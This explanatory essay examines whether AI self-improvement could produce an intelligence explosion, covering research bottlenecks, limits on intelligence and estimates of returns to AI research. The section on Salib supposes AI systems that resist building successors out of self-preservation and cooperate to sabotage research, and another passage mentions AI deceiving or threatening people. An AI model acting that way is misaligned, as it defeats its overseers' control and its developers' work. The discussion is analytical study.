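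Go offers some evidence that AI can do without human culture. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game after a few days of playing against itself. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks such cases are misleading. In *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, he points out that the systems that surpassed people by the most were trained in environments where the game was the entire world. AI research has no fixed rules and no simple test of success. He also saw no sign then that language models would go far beyond people in a narrow domain, as AlphaGo had. That judgement looks less safe now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, although mathematics is also unusually easy to check.

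### Who has the burden of proof

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, which is rare because most processes that start fast run into limits. He concludes that supporters need unusually strong evidence for the growth they assume, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide it.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives examples of feedback that does not run away. Teachers teach the next generation of teachers, but this has not led to an explosion of educational brilliance. A manufacturer can reinvest its profits in research, become more efficient and earn higher profits, yet no company has taken over the world this way. If a manufacturer spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than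 16 years to recover the investment. It can reinvest those savings, but each dollar spent on research returns too little to keep the feedback loop growing.

The essay adds that no runaway process in the planet's history has spiralled completely out of control. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers could not have appeared on a planet that such a process had destroyed, and because a process can transform the world before it levels off, as humans did. The essay itself acknowledges that feedback often produces explosive growth for a while, as when an invasive species spreads until it has covered all the available territory.

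Growth has also accelerated over a long period at least once. For thousands of years, a larger population produced more ideas, which helped to produce more food and so feed a still larger population. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, since companies could spend the proceeds of better technology directly on more AI workers. This argument doesn't provide the evidence about AI that Thorstad demands, but it does make accelerating growth seem less unusual than he suggests.

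A reader commenting on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* replied that about half a dozen quantitative models existed and that the best of them predicted an explosion. The essay's author read the researcher Tom Davidson's report on that model and found Davidson's views mostly compatible with his own, though he was more conservative than Davidson about self-improvement and the speed of takeoff. A model like this can shift the burden of proof only if its assumptions are better supported than its conclusion, and Thorstad doubts that they are.

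The burden of proof matters less when preparing for an intelligence explosion than when deciding whether to believe in one. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the matter, and an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The report concludes that governments should start preparing now.

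### Friction in research organisations

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he says that a runaway requires AI to be able to keep producing new models, each new model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent a runaway and that, in retrospect, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

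Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at research that improves a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stages in which a company turns a trained model into a product, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. He says his own team found by luck that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved a model's mathematics.

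Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who directs three or four of them gets far more done, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. According to Noahpinion, Naam has likewise argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

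Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times faster. If agents can share 90% of AI research, ten agents make it 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, but even ten thousand cannot make it ten times faster.

The maximum speed-up then depends on the remaining tenth, which Lambert expects to consist of the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take. AI that matched those researchers could supply the intuition at machine speed, and if it got through the whole tenth ten times faster, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 100. But it could not speed up a training run in the same way. His argument is therefore strong for AI that still needs human direction and weaker for AGI,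 except where experiments limit the pace of research.

A reader who expects a software intelligence explosion made a similar reply to the earlier Interconnects post, which criticised a forecast called AI 2027. In that forecast, AI that automates only programming makes research about 5 times faster, though the reader would guess 3. The speed-up reaches about 25 times only when AI beats people at AI research as a whole, including messy work on data and the search for new approaches. By then a company could use a fifth of its chips to run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, equivalent to 8 million workers. The forecast already assumes a great deal of friction, because all that extra labour makes research only 25 times faster.

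Lambert also considers office politics a minor source of friction that better models will not remove. Many of the early improvements cost less than $1 million a day in computing power, but he doubts that companies would let AI systems spend billions without people deciding which projects to back.

### From delegating tasks to an explosion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI was doing. He thinks people conflate six different things: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Any of these could happen without the next.

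People who delegate a task to AI still have to check the result. Even if AI could do every task on its own, people would still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Narayanan therefore predicts that automating all the tasks in most intellectual jobs would bring no sudden change.

Automating more of the work may not bring faster progress either. Narayanan cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is not clear that their users are much better off. He also says that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Researchers can see their output at once but can judge real progress only in retrospect, so they may maximise output instead. AI could make this worse if everyone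 uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

Some evidence against this link has appeared since. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But these are the tasks Narayanan expects AI to take over, so the finding does not show that the work between them has sped up.

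Narayanan defines full recursive self-improvement as a closed loop that runs without people. He thinks this could happen and would be dangerous, and he would rather governments regulate it than limit computing power. But he does not expect it to lead inevitably to superintelligence, because he thinks the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric generators, and they took about 40 years to learn to reorganise their factories around electricity. This is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but it is less relevant to a software company that can use a better model in its own research the same day.

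A long chain can also make a conclusion seem less likely than it is. Five independent links, each with an 80% chance of holding, would all hold only about a third of the time, but these links are not independent. AI good enough to automate a whole research process would probably also be good enough to speed up progress, and AGI could do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, because that is intellectual work too.

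### Why an AI system might refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that advanced AI is dangerous to AI systems for the same reasons it is usually said to be dangerous to people. A more capable successor might have different goals and compete with its creator for resources, or destroy it. An AI system that could not align its successor with its own goals would have good reason not to build one. Salib says that words like "reason" and "fear" can be metaphors here for how a goal-seeking system would act.

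Copying the original goal may not solve the problem. Suppose a system's training rewards it for the paper clips it makes. If it trains a successor with the same rule, the successor gets credit only for its own paper clips and becomes a rival. Even if both share a single score, training may teach them different goals. The first might have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, while the second finds casting quicker and learns to value that instead.

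Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI system learned to open chests with keys. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys at least as much as the chests.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AI learns to recognise this danger, improve itself and align its successors. Salib expects it to learn these in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AI systems could improve themselves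 without delay, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

The argument is much weaker against some kinds of self-improvement than others. A system that moved to faster hardware would mostly keep its goals, and Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the system, although building the hardware might alert people to what it was doing. Exact copies would also share its goals, unless those goals referred to the system itself. People who expect an intelligence explosion count speed and copying among the main advantages of digital researchers.

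In practice, companies decide whether to build the next model. Salib acknowledges that people in an arms race may keep improving AI regardless of what existing systems prefer, and that tool-like systems with no model of their own goals would have no reason to object. He suggests that capable systems might cooperate to sabotage the research, partly because companies tend to shut down old models when better ones arrive. But a system that expected to be replaced soon might instead help with the research, preferring a successor it had helped design, even an imperfectly aligned one.

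### Impossible, unlikely or far off

These critics reject different claims, and most of them leave room for a runaway.

| Critic | What the critic denies | What the critic allows |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh | That a runaway is likely | Superhuman AI, and possibly a tipping point somewhere |
| Chollet | That one system could set off an explosion by improving its own intelligence | Continued progress by civilisation as a whole, with AI as a tool |
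| Thorstad | That supporters have given enough evidence for the growth they assume | That better evidence could change the verdict |
| Lambert | That a fast takeoff will happen in the next few years | Self-improvement, and AI that could replace most remote workers |
| Narayanan | That current automation shows an explosion is close, or that self-improvement must lead to one | A closed loop without people |
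| Salib | That AI systems would be likely to choose to improve themselves | That they could, and that people might do it instead |

Only Chollet comes close to saying that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Walsh writes of arguments against the "possibility" of a singularity but concludes only that it is improbable. The arguments based on human bottlenecks, such as Lambert's overstretched researchers and Narayanan's work between tasks, are mainly about timing, because AGI could do that work too. Diminishing returns, scarce chips and slow experiments would remain after AGI arrived, so they bear more directly on whether AI progress would run away.

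## Why a general intelligence could still find problems hard

The word "general" in artificial general intelligence refers to the range of problems a system can attempt, not to how easily it solves them. A pocket calculator is very narrow, yet long division is trivial for it. People are the standard example of general intelligence. Most adults could learn some Portuguese, some tax law and some chess, but even the cleverest find the open problems of science and mathematics hard. AGI would be fast and easy to copy, but by definition it need only match the breadth of human ability at about the human level.

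Superintelligence implies more capability than AGI, but it is still defined by comparison with people. A system could forecast the weather far better than any meteorologist and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

Under a formal definition of intelligence, even the best possible agent would also fail at some tasks. Hutter treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He measures it from 0 to 1 by averaging an agent's performance over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score, which he calls AIXI, makes the best available decision everywhere. Nobody could build AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power, but even it would be wrong half the time when guessing the toss of a fair coin.

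### Sources of difficulty

Some problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to search. Twenty wedding guests can sit in twenty chairs in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need 77 years to try them all. For 25 guests it would need almost 500 million years. Intelligence can greatly reduce the search, because a sensible planner seats couples together, separates relatives who don't get along and never considers most of the plans. But this works only if the problem has a pattern to exploit. A long random password has none, and complexity theorists try to establish which other problems lack shortcuts.

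Other problems are hard because facts are missing. Even a brilliant doctor cannot work out a stranger's blood group just by thinking. Intelligence reduces this difficulty too, since a doctor who knows that both parents have group O can infer that their child almost certainly does. But when the known facts fit several answers, somebody has to do a test. Chaotic systems are an extreme case, because predicting them far ahead would take impossibly precise measurements. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.

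Some processes take time, such as bread dough rising. Intelligence can shorten some waits and avoid others, as when a baker moves the dough somewhere warmer or makes flatbread instead. But each of these processes, including many laboratory experiments and clinical trials, has a minimum duration that no amount of thought can change.

Greater intelligence cannot change physical limits. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 335 kilojoules, however well the kettle is designed. A more intelligent designer could only get closer to that limit, which would save little energy because kettles already put most of their energy into the water. Computers are still very far from their physical limits, so a more intelligent designer could improve them a great deal.

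Many plans also depend on other people's choices. A homeowner who wants to build an extension may need a neighbour to sell a strip of garden. A clever homeowner can make a better offer or redesign the extension, but the neighbour can still refuse. An AI system that deceived or threatened people could get past more refusals, which is one reason to worry about such systems.

Finally, a problem may be hard because nobody has specified the goal. A travel agent cannot plan the best holiday for a family that hasn't decided whether it wants to rest or climb mountains. A more intelligent agent could help by asking better questions, but until the family decides, there is no right answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises a much larger problem of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks people could live with deep purpose even if AI were better than everyone at everything,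 but he believes society as a whole would have to work out how.

Intelligence removes a difficulty completely only when the difficulty was a lack of intelligence. A letter in a foreign language is hard for a household where nobody can read it but easy for a good translator, because all the facts are on the page. A great many unsolved problems could be like that letter.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

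Amodei offers a way to think about these limits together in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output that one more unit of an input brings while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, he suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five factors would still hold it back:

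| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow and react at a fixed speed | Methods that replace animal experiments with work in laboratory dishes |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another very far ahead | Better tools for measuring and altering cells, in biology; none for chaos |
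| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | A better system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to restrict AI heavily at first. Over time, he thinks, intelligence will find ways around more and more of them, although physical laws are absolute. This is plausible, but a way around one factor often depends on another. A bigger accelerator provides data only after governments agree to pay for it and engineers spend years building it. But people need to find each workaround only once. After a laboratory method replaces an animal test, every later experiment that uses the method is faster.

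Amodei applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. In 2024 he thought that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit what the better AI could do. He rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, but he thinks AI might defeat most diseases within five to ten years of reaching the level he describes. His list of limiting factors shows that limits exist, but not how much they would restrict what AI can do.

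Amodei's later essays keep this framework but change the emphasis. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats that the response time of the physical world may limit AI, and also predicts a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that AI simulations may soon replace some of the slow experiments needed to approve a drug, which would ease one of the limits he described earlier.

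The biggest change comes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He had discussed that possibility in a footnote in 2024. The footnote already expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly and was about the effect on everything else, so this is not quite a reversal. His forecast for medicine has changed much less. He still says that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, although he now counts from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. We would expect faster AI progress to make little difference to that forecast if biology limits the pace more than intelligence does, but one person's round numbers are weak evidence.

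In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Room above the human level

How far AI can outdo people at a task depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and the game always ends in a draw when both sides do, so a superintelligence could do no better. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who chooses by rolling a die will break even in the long run against any opponent.

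Programs already beat the best human players at chess and Go. They could still improve a good deal, though human opponents would hardly notice because they already lose. A program could play either game perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a computer that plays chess this way, but probably not Go.

Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades. A person needs a few minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, while an ordinary computer chip can do billions of such multiplications every second. This has changed the world a great deal without causing a singularity, which suggests that being vastly better at one task may do little for other tasks.

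The room for improvement also depends on how skill is measured. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill approaches a perfect score of 1. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny. But if skill is measured as 1 divided by the distance from perfection, the same improvement takes the program from 100 to 1,000, and its score goes to infinity as its play becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since the program is only slightly better than before. Still, a slight advantage can matter a lot in a competition, such as a race decided by a split second.

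Like Walsh, Hutter sees no good reason to think people are near the top of the scale of general intelligence, though he cannot rule it out.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter distinguishes computing power from intelligence with a thought experiment about a society of people who live as software inside a computer. If the computer runs twice as fast, the people and their surroundings speed up equally, so they have the same thoughts and make the same mistakes as before. They notice the change only if they can see the outside world, which now seems to move at half speed. To an outside observer, they act faster but no more cleverly. If the extra computing power is used to add more people instead, the society may produce more inventions per year, but none of its members becomes more intelligent.

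Speeding up an AI system's thinking but not its surroundings gives it more time to consider each thing it observes. This can help, just as a chess player with an hour for each move plays better than one with a minute. But the system also gets less new information for each hour of thought. If it thinks 100 times faster than a person, a month-long experiment takes more than eight years of its own time. In one calendar year it could do a century's worth of pure mathematics, which needs little from the outside world, but it would get only twelve results in a field where each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last.

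Hutter accepts that speed and intelligence cannot be cleanly separated. Many algorithms give better answers the longer they run, so extra computing power can make a system more intelligent if the system uses it to think further, not just to reach the same answer sooner.

### Problems that were easier than they looked

People often misjudge how hard a problem is because they go by how hard they find it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from 2023, argues that a proof that a problem is hard in general shows little about the particular case somebody needs to solve. That case may have a pattern to exploit, an approximate answer may be enough, or there may be a way to avoid the problem. One example in the discussion below the post is computer chip design. Trying designs at random would take practically forever, and someone who had never heard of a modern processor might guess that nobody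 could design one. According to the same discussion, even a superintelligence may be unable to break some ciphers, but this might hardly matter if it could get what it wanted another way.

Some discoveries also come late because nobody thinks of them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes delays like this as a sign that ingenuity was scarcer than data or equipment. He also notes that the same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. He thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. As with the transformer, hindsight makes the missed opportunity look more obvious than it was, but the example still shows that a problem can go unsolved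 for decades without being hard in itself.

Lists of things AI cannot do have shrunk quickly too. Early image generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed such weaknesses were inherent in the technology. According to Amodei, companies have fixed nearly all of them, often within a few months. AI has also predicted the structures of proteins, a notoriously hard problem, and solved open problems in mathematics. This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a task will always be beyond AI. But most of these tasks were hard because AI lacked skill or a good way to search. Success at them is much weaker evidence that AI could manage without facts it doesn't have or avoid waiting for slow physical processes, and no evidence that it could get around physical laws.

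These difficulties therefore limit what a singularity could achieve, but they don't give reason to doubt that AI can surpass people, who face the same obstacles and are less able to work around them. Only relative ability matters in a contest, and Amodei warns of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power". The best chess programs beat every human player even though nobody has solved chess.

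## Whether self-improvement outpaces diminishing returns

An intelligence explosion can happen only if the research capacity that AI adds keeps outweighing the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Yudkowsky's *k* both express this condition, but neither comes with a good way to measure it. Economists have a model of how ordinary research gets harder, and when that model is applied to AI, the condition depends on one number.

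### A model of the software loop

The model describes a company whose stock of chips is fixed and whose AI can do all of its AI research. The efficiency of the company's software is *A*, so doubling *A* halves the computation needed for the same performance. The cumulative research on that software is *R*. The model assumes that A = R^r, so efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative research doubles. For example, doubling the research doubles efficiency twice if r is 2, but research must double twice to double efficiency once if r is 0.5.

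Software progress feeds back on itself because more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Doubling software efficiency, *A*, doubles their number, so research per month is proportional to *A*.

Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long.

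Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | about 320 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | about 38 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | about 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. That takes just over three years at r = 1.2 and nearly 27 years at r = 0.7.

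The dividing line is r = 1, where the research needed for each doubling of efficiency grows exactly as fast as the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and at r = 1.2 infinitely many doublings would take a total of only 55 months. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising indefinitely, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Progress could still be too fast to manage with r below 1. Software efficiency now doubles roughly every six months, with people doing most of the research, and a fully automated laboratory would probably start much faster. If its first doubling took one month, the first five would take about ten months even at r = 0.7, compared with two and a half years at a steady six months each. So r determines whether progress accelerates after automation, but not how large the initial jump is.

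The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and it includes only the number of researchers, not how clever they are. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion in labour more than in intelligence. He thinks the model may give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could work on becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run.

### The time each turn takes

In the model above, every gain goes back into research the moment somebody finds it, but real feedback takes time. Ord compares it to a microphone 30 metres from its speaker, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound has to cross the gap. The time for one turn of the loop, which he calls the generation time, can be far longer in AI research. He suggests that redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a successor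 to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

If r stays at 1.2 in the worked example but better software joins the research only every three months, when a training run ends, ten doublings take 48 months instead of 38. After 55 months, when efficiency would be infinite in the smooth model, it is about 6,300 times its starting value. Growth keeps accelerating, but efficiency never becomes infinite, as in Ord's earlier example of six-month turns.

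Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a fixed date only if both the steps get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit.

Whether growth has a true vertical asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be, as two of his examples show. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value, so a system at 10 would jump to 10,240 in one turn. Its capability is still finite at every date, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to capability. Capability then reaches infinity after about a century, although the first trillion turns raise it by only about 28. The first system should worry anyone concerned about AI's effects on the world far more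 than the second.

A smooth model can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. For example, growth is doubly exponential if the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*. Ord suggests this could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He argues that this kind of growth is a narrow possibility in smooth models but becomes the default once each round of improvement takes time. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the approach to a singularity, but continuing the pattern never produces one.

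(Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent. In the smooth model above, his exponent equals 2 − 1/r, so both numbers cross the dividing line at 1.)

He thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Progress would then begin as an exponential at human speed, speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, and settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter. It would finally level off as capability approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be the best possible intelligence, or it might be the best that neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data allow, which could be much lower.

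So r > 1 still means acceleration. The table above is a fair guide to the early doublings, but it becomes unreliable once a doubling takes less time than a turn of the loop. With three-month turns and r = 1.2, that happens around the seventh doubling. Ord adds that even if the shape of the curve didn't change, research that ran ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What Moore's law shows

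The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Sceptics can reasonably cite this as a warning. If a field needs 18 times the staff just to maintain its pace, an automated laboratory could add a great many researchers without speeding up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from Bloom's work that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research, and that growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed the same.

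But the same record implies an r of almost 5, far above the dividing line, if cumulative research grew about as fast as the workforce. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. In about 40 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times, or once every two years. Chip density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research.

Both readings can be true, because returns diminished for each researcher while the total return was still high. There was no explosion because better chips did not produce more chip designers. Companies had to find and pay those people, and their number grew far more slowly than the number of transistors. AI that could design chips would change that, which strengthens the case for the explosion through chip technology described in *three types of intelligence explosion*.

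The figure for chips is weak evidence about software, however. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors because they started so far from the physical limits, and nobody knows how much learning algorithms can still improve. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't double what people can do with a computer.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r for AI by making the same comparison between growth in efficiency and growth in research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. For efficiency, they collected studies of how much less computing power AI needed over time to reach the same performance.

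Algorithmic efficiency improves at widely different rates in different fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train a leading image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in machine translation, every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, although those studies were rougher and covered shorter periods. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Outside AI, close to half of all classes of algorithm hardly improved over several decades.

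Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. They consider the eight-month estimate too slow because it leaves out improvements that companies make after pre-training. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, but they consider that too fast because cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the drop. They settle on six months, and conclude that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing, which puts r above 1 and makes a software intelligence explosion plausible.

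Cunningham and colleagues collect several later estimates of yearly progress and report that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. To check how firm that "probably" is, the table below converts these figures into values of r, assuming that research effort grew at the same rate as staff.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research doubles each year | r if research triples each year |
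|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of the largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | Forethought's six-month doubling | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are above 1, but not by enough that they should convince a sceptic. The two estimates of yearly progress across all stages of training differ by a factor of nearly three, which is enough to move a value from barely above 1 to well above it. The staff figures are also rough, because a company's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers.

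r may be higher than these figures suggest, because they measure only how efficiently AI can do what it could already do. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model to hold a useful conversation, and nobody knows how to express that as a gain in efficiency. Forethought considers improvements of this kind substantial and possibly more important than the ones people can measure. If automated researchers kept making them, the loop would be stronger than the efficiency data imply.

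However, some of the measured progress may depend on buying more chips, which is why the estimates for small and large models differ. Several of the best ideas in AI help large models much more than small ones, so researchers see their full value only because companies keep training larger models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms add nothing once they are good enough for the computing power available, so an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving. The real effect is much milder, but r with fixed chips could still be well below the value estimated from historical data.

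Even a precise estimate would describe only the past. Ord stresses that whether growth becomes explosive depends on the whole future path of returns, and that strong returns later can make up for weak ones over one stretch. He would treat a measured value above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below it as limited evidence against. Because the measurements are noisy and small differences near the threshold greatly affect the outcome, we can learn very little from a value like 1.1.

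### How strong the loop is today

In the model so far, AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when AI does only part of it. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. This is a lower standard than an "intelligence explosion", which they define as infinite capability in finite time.

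One way to model the self-improvement loop is to multiply three factors: r, the return to research; how much AI capability rises with software efficiency; and how much research effort rises with AI capability. If the product is greater than 1, each gain leads to a proportionately larger one.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training computation went with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation.

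Nobody has measured the third link well, but one can calculate how strong it would have to be to keep the loop going. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. That doubling raises a model's score by 4.5 points, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

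They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff thought it made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the February 2025 model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. In the loop, a doubling of software efficiency now raises research productivity by just under half, but it would need to double it.

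Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up their tasks need not speed up research equally, because research needs more than labour. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI kept becoming more useful. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points may be worth more than earlier ones.

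The result also depends heavily on r. If algorithms are improving tenfold each year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and each point has to add only about 7%, so the same 9% would already put the loop above the threshold. The 9% is too doubtful to establish that the loop is above the threshold, but for the same reason the gap between 9% and 15% is weak evidence that it is below. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

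There may be no obvious sign when the loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, self-improvement feeds on itself. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of AI capability. A company could cross it before progress visibly sped up, or make very fast progress without crossing it. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Hyperdimensional, critics of that finding argue that progress can be this fast without crossing the threshold, since Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

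### Spurts, narrow skills and money

The loop could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and they think this will probably cause growth spurts that die out. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

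Self-improvement might also accelerate only some abilities, as in Chalmers's example of programming. AI might become extremely good at the well-defined problems that come up in AI research, which would make it better at solving more of them, while it improved only slowly at work that is hard to check. The effect on the economy might then be small. But the acceleration might not stay narrow, because a system built to do well on narrow tests might discover a much better way to learn, which would help with everything else.

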